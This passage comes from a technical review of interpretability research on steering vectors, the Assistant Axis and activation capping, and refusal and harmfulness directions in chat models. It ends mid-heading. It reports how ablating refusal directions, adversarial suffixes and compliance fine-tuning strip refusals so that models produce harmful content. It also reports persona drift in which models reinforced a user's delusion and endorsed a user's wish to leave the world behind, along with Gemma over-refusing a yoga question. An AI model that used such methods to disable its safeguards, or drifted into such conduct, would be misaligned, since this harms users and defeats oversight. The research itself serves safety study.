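Suppose two unit vectors have a cosine of $c$ and each trait's readout matches its own vector. Removing from the first vector everything it shares with the second leaves $1 - c^2$ of its effect on its own trait. With $c = 0.3$, 91% of the effect remains, so the drop in strength would hardly be noticeable. A large drop therefore means either that the traits' combined overlap was much larger, or that the shared part contributed more to steering than its length would suggest.

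*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) identifies interference between steering vectors as the main obstacle to setting several traits at once. Its method trains each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have shifted. Without this step, the model reached the requested combination of traits much less often. This suggests that the traits are not fully independent, because training the vectors in sequence should otherwise have made little difference.

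These findings conflict less than they appear to. A cosine similarity of 0.2 between two trait vectors is small for the purpose of combining the traits, but far larger than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions. The studies also use different models and extraction methods. Traits seem to add approximately in some combinations and interfere in others, so a researcher can't assume that applying one trait's vector will leave other traits unchanged.

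### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters as well as traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning mode off, and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. Each model also answered 1,200 times as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.

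A judge model then sorted the responses by whether the tested model had taken on the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of full and partial performances separately, so one role could produce two vectors. Each role vector is an average without a contrasting set, so they subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from it.

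They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. They repeated the analysis with persona vectors for 240 traits.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components that explain 70% of variance among roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
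| Components that explain 70% of variance among traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The first component was similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role aligned with the component in each model, and these loadings correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine. Among traits, the first component ran from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

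The first component won't necessarily have this meaning in every model, so Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis directly as a difference in means:

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation over the default assistant's responses, and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of the role vectors for fully performed roles. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in each model. The two are clearly related, but at a cosine of 0.71 the first component accounts for only about half of the axis's squared length.

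Steering along the axis changed how readily the models took on other identities. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as debugger and economist, which models usually perform while still describing themselves as AI. When steered away from the assistant, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, and Llama took on both equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

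They also tested 1,100 combinations of a question and a jailbreak that tells the model to play a character willing to cause harm. Without steering, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions without the jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful responses significantly, but refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. More often, the model answered harmlessly. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist and the user asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested a boycott instead of sabotage.

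### Persona drift and activation capping

A model can also leave its default character during an ordinary conversation. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models under study stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

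Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicted much of the model's position on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). The model seems to respond mainly to what the user has just written, so it may move further from the assistant persona mostly because the user's messages become more emotional or more probing. Lambert instead describes the movement as a slow drift that builds up from turn to turn.

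One experiment tested whether distance from the assistant makes harm more likely. Each model played a role while answering an innocuous question, then received a harmful request. The position on the axis during the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to 15% to 27% of the variance. Responses near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones, but a large distance didn't guarantee harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

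Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift with activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls too low on the axis:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted projection onto it. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 5$. The activation $(4, 7)$ has a projection of 8, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation $(1, 3)$ has a projection of 3, so capping adds $2v$ to produce $(2.2, 4.6)$, whose projection is 5. Ordinary steering would add the same vector to both activations.

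Lu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections from their earlier role-play and default responses, which is close to the default assistant's average. Capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the layers and threshold based on performance on these evaluations, so capping might work somewhat less well on new jailbreaks.

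They also replayed conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were awakening an AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen told the user that they were "touching the edges of something real", whereas the capped version hedged and didn't reinforce the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the messages as signs of serious distress. These cases link the axis to flattery and care for the user, but they are single conversations chosen to illustrate the problem.

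### The same axis before assistant training

If a base model (the model before fine-tuning) already contains the axis, fine-tuning did not create it. Lu and colleagues ran the fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B's responses through its base version and repeated the analysis. Role vectors from the two versions had cosine similarities above 0.99, and the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

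These figures are less striking than they appear because both models processed the same text. The close match suggests that the base model already represents the differences between a consultant's prose and a bard's, but it doesn't show that the base model would produce either character or that the axis would influence its output.

Steering provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Completions about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, became more common, and those about religious and spiritual purposes became less common. In self-descriptions, the models more often used words like "friendly" and "helpful". The axis therefore had related effects before assistant training. Lu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning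 builds the assistant partly out of helpful human characters the model learned from its training text.

### Why few dimensions need not mean one cause

The 70% in the analysis refers to variation among role vectors, each of which is an average over many responses to the same list of questions. Averaging removes much of the variation from one reply to the next, so the figure doesn't show that a model's character, and therefore its safety, depends mostly on a single direction.

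The persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 assistant replies to ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues think that much of the rest reflects content and syntax. It could also include separate representations of whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. These percentages don't measure how much the components affect behaviour. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is a single dimension among thousands, but it has a large effect on refusal.

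The components also depend on which roles the researchers chose. For example, each role could be described with two numbers, one for how theatrical it is and one for how readily it breaks rules. If the list contains only a trickster at $(1, 1)$ and an auditor at $(-1, -1)$, a single component explains all the variance. Adding a law-abiding actor at $(1, -1)$ and a crooked accountant at $(-1, 1)$ spreads the variance equally over two dimensions. The first list makes theatricality and rule-breaking look like a single trait, even though the model is the same. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete.

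Agreement between the models also weakens after the first component. On the second role component, loadings for Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlated below 0.61 with those of either other model. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to both. If refusal or honesty depends on these later components, two models could share an Assistant Axis and still generalize differently.

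The direction of greatest variation doesn't always control behaviour. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), several nearly perpendicular directions matched Big Five traits, but the directions of maximum variance didn't work for steering. Explicit personality descriptions in the prompt also consistently overrode the steering vectors. Lu and colleagues got good results using their first component instead of the Assistant Axis, so the largest component can matter, but researchers have to test this for each set of characters.

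### What a common cause in character would predict

If position on the Assistant Axis were the common cause of honesty, harmlessness and refusal, moving a model towards the assistant should strengthen all three, and moving it away should weaken them. Characters that lie more should also refuse fewer dangerous requests. If fine-tuning made a model more flattering and less likely to refuse, holding its activations at their old position on the axis should undo both changes. This last prediction is especially useful because it would fail if training had changed the two dispositions separately.

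Both steering and capping reduced harmful answers, which fits the prediction about harmlessness well. The evidence on refusal is mixed because most of the improvement came from harmless answers rather than refusals. In one conversation, however, Qwen had been giving unethical advice as an insider-trading broker when the user switched to ordinary requests for explanations. Its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A clearer test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the axis controls refusal itself, steering towards the assistant should make the model refuse more of these too.

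Honesty is mostly untested. In Qwen, "transparent" is among the traits closest to the assistant end of the axis, but this closeness is a cosine between two directions and doesn't measure whether the model lies. Feng and colleagues let models choose their own personality adjustments before answering TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models tended to strengthen the dependable vector. Accuracy rose from 63% to 66% in one Qwen model and from 52% to 54% in another, and didn't change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains are small and concern accuracy rather than honesty.

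The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant but differ in how much harm they do, so harmlessness must depend on more than a character's position on the axis. If the common cause were the whole character, including the later components, the hypothesis would predict very little, because with up to 19 components, almost any combination of dispositions could change together or separately. To make it testable, researchers would have to specify in advance which part of the character affects which disposition, as with the persona subspace that some fine-tuning studies link to emergent misalignment.

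## Steering and ablation studies of refusal

Steering a model towards the assistant persona mostly made its answers safer without making it refuse more often. Refusal itself is much easier to control. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction could switch refusal off or on in each of the 13 chat models they tested. It matters how literally we take this result, because if every refusal depends on one direction, anything that moves a model along it should change refusals of every kind.

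### The single-direction result

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets.

In the first test, they ablated the direction at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these, while the ablated models refused far fewer and often produced harmful content. In the second test, they added the direction at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because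 yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests without it, and sufficient because adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Neither result rules out other directions that are also necessary or sufficient. The tests also covered only refusals of harmful requests.

Some evidence, limited to one adversarial suffix in one small model, suggests that models use the refusal direction in normal operation. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B refusing when it follows a harmful request. This suffix reduced activation along the direction to a level similar to that for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high.

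Ablation had little effect on scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, but accuracy on TruthfulQA consistently fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. This could indicate a link between refusal and truthfulness, or it may be because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

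Ablation also worked less well in Llama 2 with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. On a separate benchmark, the ablated 7B model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's content doesn't fully explain the difference, but the model clearly still refused some requests after ablation.

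### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that pass the same two tests. They trained a vector, instead of averaging activations, so that adding more of it would make refusal steadily more likely and ablating it would stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

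Ablating these trained directions lowered TruthfulQA accuracy less than ablating the difference in means. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means ablated, and 56.7 with the trained direction ablated. Across seven models, the loss of accuracy was 40% smaller on average with the trained directions. Much of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from how researchers extracted the direction.

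Wollschläger and colleagues then trained several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together, so that their combinations would control refusal too. The result is a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two directions, the cone is the wedge between them. The coefficients can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

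They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They ablated 256 directions sampled from each cone, and the least effective directions were weaker in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions. The maximum of five dimensions is therefore not a count of separate refusal mechanisms.

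A cone of refusal directions can arise from a single rule. Suppose a model refuses whenever $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests have the activation $(1, 1)$ and harmless ones have $(0, 0)$. Ablating $(1, 0)$ turns the harmful activation into $(0, 1)$, whose coordinates sum to 1, so the model complies. Ablating $(0, 1)$ has the same effect. Adding two units of either direction to the harmless activation raises the sum to 2, so the model refuses.

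Every direction between these two also passes both tests. For a unit vector at angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, ablation leaves a sum of $1 - \sin 2\theta$, which is at most 1, and adding two units gives at least 2. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though its decision depends on one sum. Ablation works least well at the edges of this cone, and Wollschläger and colleagues also report that the edges of their cones tend to degrade first.

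### Representational independence

To find out whether the directions control separate mechanisms, it isn't enough to make them perpendicular. At a single layer, ablating a unit vector $v$ doesn't change the component along a perpendicular vector $r$:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x$$

But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation. If that layer normally adds $r$ when $v$ is present, ablating $v$ also removes $r$.

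Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and ran 128 harmful instructions through the model. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter criterion. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

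Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ with $\mu$ ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. Removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears, even after the intervening layers have processed the altered activations. In practice, the researchers trained directions to make these changes small at the last token of harmful instructions.

They found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating any one of them suppressed refusals far more than ablating a random vector, although the directions they found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers did not produce a similar improvement.

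Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. There is good evidence that researchers can separately remove several contributions to refusal, but those contributions may still combine into one decision. In the example above, ablating $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ unchanged, yet the model refuses or complies according to their sum.

Another risk is that directions trained for their effect act through pathways the model doesn't normally use. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it, and 36% of them succeeded as jailbreaks, about the same rate as ablating the direction. But the optimization also rewarded compliance directly, so the suffixes could have worked in other ways. The search is also unlikely to find mechanisms for different kinds of refusal, because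 every direction was trained towards the same set of replies.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues studied different kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Their 11 categories include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests that lack necessary information, and requests that treat the model as human. For each category, they computed a difference in means between 32 requests the model refused and 32 harmless ones it answered.

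In Gemma, cosine similarities between the directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They ranged from 0.92 between hate speech and crime to −0.06 between incomplete requests and over-refusal. Directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. Topic alone doesn't explain them either, since every category covered many subjects.

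The typical cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence for a common refusal mechanism than it seems. Ten of the categories share a pool of harmless prompts, so their directions start from the same point, the mean of that pool. If the means for two categories and the harmless pool are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The angle between the two directions is then 60° and their cosine is 0.5, whatever the categories have in common.

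Steering provides more direct evidence of a common effect. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. At the highest strength, all 11 made Gemma refuse nearly everything, but any sufficiently strong refusal vector would do that. Lower strengths allow a better comparison. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of benign ones:

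| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The crime direction works at lower strengths than the direction for treating the model as human, but the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing benign ones is similar. Gemma refused 66% of benign prompts and practically all harmful ones with the crime direction at strength 30 and with the other direction at strength 60. Over-refusal at strength 10 is unexpectedly below the 50% Joad and colleagues give for the unsteered model, so comparisons between directions are more reliable than comparisons with the unsteered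 model.

The directions also affected how the model refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for requests that treat it as human replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. This effect was clearest in Gemma, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human always produced refusals about the model's abilities. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for the same category mostly produced safety refusals.

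In Gemma, ablating any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14.1% of refusals across the combined test set, and most stopped under 2%. Joad and colleagues interpret this as poor transfer between categories. But ablating the safety directions barely reduced refusals of safety-related requests either, so this result doesn't show that the categories are separate.

Directions built from prompts mixed across all the categories worked better. According to the main results, they stopped 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. But these figures match the best of several ways of building directions in the detailed results, and not all of those mixed the categories. The evenly mixed directions, built from three prompts per category, stopped an average of 45.8% of refusals in Gemma, 37.9% in Llama and 35.0% in Qwen. This still suggests a common component, though a weaker one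 than the main results suggest.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues explain these results with sparse autoencoders. They looked at the token just before the reply for features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. They then ranked the features for each category and compared the lists.

In their account, refusals share a core of features and each category adds its own. Suppose the core is a unit vector $s$, and two categories add unit vectors $a$ and $b$, which are perpendicular to $s$ and to each other. The refusal directions are then $s + a$ and $s + b$, with a cosine of 0.5. Steering with either direction adds the same amount of $s$ and so increases refusal equally, while $a$ and $b$ change the wording or the reason given.

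In layer 20 of Gemma, 893 of the 16,384 features were among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories, far more than random lists would share. However, a sparse autoencoder activates few features for each token, so lists this long probably include many features that hardly distinguish refused requests from answered ones. Features tied near zero could make the lists look more alike than they are.

Steering with much smaller sets of features gives better support. For each category, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten features and added the result to the activations. In Gemma, this increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, as the original directions had. Random features had much weaker effects. A weighted sum of each category's refusal features also closely matched the category's original direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

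It is less clear what the core features represent. A language model labelled them by looking at the prompts that activated them most, and the labels depended on which prompts were used. One feature's label concerned harmful public messages in the combined data, but unsupported media formats when the prompts were about the model's abilities. The feature could represent something common to both, or several things at once.

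### How one control can serve several sources

The single-direction result is compatible with the later findings if different reasons for refusing contribute to the same decision. Suppose $x_1$ measures how harmful a request seems, $x_2$ measures how incomplete it is, and the model refuses when $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$. A harmful request has the activation $(1, 0)$ and an incomplete one has $(0, 1)$.

Adding one unit of either direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request. Ablating $(1, 0)$ stops only the refusals of harmful requests. Ablating the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$ or $(-0.5, 0.5)$, whose coordinates sum to 0, and stops refusals of both kinds. A single direction can therefore control refusal even when refusal has separate causes.

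Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how activations in Llama 3 8B shifted when they fine-tuned the model to refuse jailbreaks. They found a similar arrangement, in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller perpendicular directions represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. Some of the smaller directions promoted the dominant one and others suppressed it.

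Refusals do not all depend on the same direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals by a model instructed to refuse everything. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction was enough to induce refusal. Ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests but had little effect on refusals that followed from the general instruction.

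They also extracted directions from examples of general refusal, but ablating even five of these did not control it. The ablation was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. The comparison with the safety directions is uneven here, because those came from the end of the request and the general ones came from the end of a completed reply. The general directions may therefore represent the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the safety direction failed to suppress instructed refusals.

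Over-refusal is another partial exception. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.4 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and the over-refusal direction varied from task to task. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced both kinds of refusal, but refusals of harmful requests fell more, so a developer who used this ablation to fix over-refusal would lose more wanted refusals than unwanted ones.

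Newer work also looks for multiple refusal directions in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found multidimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3 as well as Qwen 2.5. It remains unclear how subspaces found by different methods relate to one another.

Refusal also doesn't have to depend on a single direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly finds a refusal direction and teaches the model to refuse without it. After this training, ablating all ten directions it found raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. Refusal may have moved partly into nonlinear computations that methods for finding directions can't detect. If a single direction controls refusal in a model, that may therefore be a result of how the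 model was trained.

### Whether the direction represents harm

None of these steering and ablation results establishes what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, a model might comply after ablation because it no longer detects that a request is harmful. Alternatively, it might still detect the harm but no longer refuse in response.

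The results of adding the direction are just as ambiguous. We would expect Gemma's reply about the dangers of yoga if the direction made yoga seem harmful, but also if the direction made Gemma refuse and Gemma then gave the kind of reason that usually accompanies a refusal.

The ambiguity comes from the contrast, since the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. The difference in means is a sum of two parts:

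$$\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}} = \big(\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, refused}}\big) + \big(\mu_{\text{harmless, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}\big)$$

In the first part, the model refuses both sets of requests, which differ only in harmfulness and any incidental details of topic or wording. In the second, both sets are harmless and only the model's response differs.

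Joad and colleagues compared the usual refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B with the direction for refusals of harmless requests and found an average cosine of only about 0.10. Both directions are measured from the same harmless, answered requests, which would normally raise the cosine. The low value therefore suggests that most of the usual refusal direction comes from differences between harmful and harmless requests. The size of this contribution is uncertain, because the cosine rose to 0.39 when they built the usual refusal direction from a different dataset, and the direction for refusals of harmless requests was less stable.

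For the same reason, an overlap between this direction and one for flattery or persona would be hard to interpret. It could mean that flattery changes what the model treats as harmful, or how readily the model refuses what it already treats as harmful. To distinguish these, researchers need cases where the model accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues used such cases to identify a separate harmfulness direction.

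## Experiments that separate judging harm from refusing

Zhao and colleagues collected harmless requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B refused, and harmful requests that they accepted. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" For the harmful requests, the researchers relied heavily on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, because the models refused nearly everything in collections of more blatantly harmful requests.

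### What each token position holds

Leaving out the template tokens that follow the request reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2. This suggests that the models partly form the decision to refuse at these tokens. However, leaving them out also makes the prompt unlike those the models were trained on, which could itself weaken refusal.

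For the main test, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones at each layer. They then scored each of the other requests by which average its activation $h$ resembled more:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, accepted}})$$

The requests on which judgement and behaviour disagree should score differently depending on what the position represents:

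| Request | Score if the position tracks harm | Score if it tracks refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless but refused | Negative | Positive |

The average scores matched the harm column at the last token of the request in all three models. They matched the refusal column at the last template token, although in Llama 2 only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried two earlier tokens and all the template tokens in between, but only the last token of the request tracked harm in every model.

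Some information about harm reaches the last prompt token, so the split between positions is incomplete. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a probe at that token distinguished ten categories of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance. This information may be mostly about topic, since the probe already scored 0.903 after the first layer.

### The harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction as a difference in means at the last template token:

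$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{request}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{request}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

The average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2, a small overlap but more than random directions would produce. This value is hard to interpret because the model refused most of the harmful requests used to find the harmfulness direction. Both directions therefore come from similar sets of requests, and some of the angle between them may reflect how activations change from one token to another.

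Adding either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests. At the best layers for Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2, perhaps because judging a request harmful isn't always enough to make a model refuse it. These results don't show what either direction represents, since both lead to the same behaviour. To find out, the researchers needed a task in which judging a request more harmful should make the model's reply sound less like a refusal.

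### The reply-inversion task

The prompt starts with "User wants to", followed by a request such as how to kill the lights in a room, and then the question "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A model usually says "Certainly" when it is about to help and "No" when it is about to decline, but here "Certainly" means that the request could cause harm. Steering that makes the model judge the request more harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", while steering that makes it decline should produce "No".

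In Qwen2, the two directions had the following effects:

| Request | Unsteered reply | Steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Add refusal | Stays mostly at "No" |
| Harmless | "No" | Subtract refusal | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract refusal | Stays mostly at "Certainly" |

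Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" here. A change in judged harm accounts for both results. They are hard to explain by word choice, because a direction that merely promoted agreeable words or merely promoted refusal would produce only one of them.

The refusal direction is more ambiguous. It might make the model decline without affecting its judgement, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, or it might make the model favour negative replies in general, which would also fit all the results. It is unlikely to encode only the word "No", because adding it to ordinary requests produces standard refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot". The researchers also used prompts that asked whether the request encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, but these can't separate the two explanations, because "Certainly" always meant harmful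 and "No" always meant harmless. A better test would be to steer the model along the refusal direction while it answers factual questions with "Certainly" or "No". If this changed correct answers of "Certainly" to "No", the direction would encode more than refusal.

The refusal direction might also raise judged harm without this showing in the reply. Suppose it raises judged harm by $a$ and the tendency to decline by $b$. On an ordinary request, both effects favour refusal and add up to $a + b$. In the inversion task, higher judged harm favours "Certainly" while the tendency to decline favours "No", so the preference for "Certainly" over "No" changes by $a - b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the change is $-2$ and the model still answers "No", although it judges the request more harmful than before. The task therefore shows only that the push towards declining is stronger than any change in judged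 harm. Asking for "A" or "B" instead would remove most of this conflict.

The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including those in the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the earlier tokens. One control avoided this difference in position. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions and added each resulting direction before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last token of the request changed the most replies.

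Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried the same kind of steering on other models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But when he repeated the Llama experiment and added random directions of the same length as a control, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence for a harmfulness direction is therefore stronger in Qwen models than in Llama.

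### Different kinds of harm

Treating harmfulness as a single direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

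They then used the inversion task on harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence. At the best layer, subtracting the harmfulness direction for the same category changed every reply to "No", and so did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning changed only 32% of replies, and the average direction across all the categories changed 52%. In this model, refusal looks more uniform across categories than the judgements that lead to it. Training that changes how the model judges one kind of harm might therefore not affect how it judges other kinds.

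### Harm recognition after fine-tuning

If judging harm and refusing are separate, training should be able to change one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which they generated by steering the original model against its refusal direction. The fine-tuned models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but their harmfulness scores at the last token of the request hardly changed.

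This is good evidence that a model can stop refusing but keep the information that a request is harmful. The training rewarded only the words of the reply, so it put little pressure on the model to change how it represented the request. Longer training, or training on false claims that the requests were harmless, might have a different effect.

Another result from the same models complicates the division between token positions. At the last template token, the researchers subtracted the average activation for accepted harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the models now also accepted. This difference can't reflect refusing one set and accepting the other, yet adding it to the activations for harmless requests still caused many refusals. Either a refusal signal remained but was too weak to stop the models from answering, or the template token also held information about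 harm that could trigger refusal.

### Latent Guard

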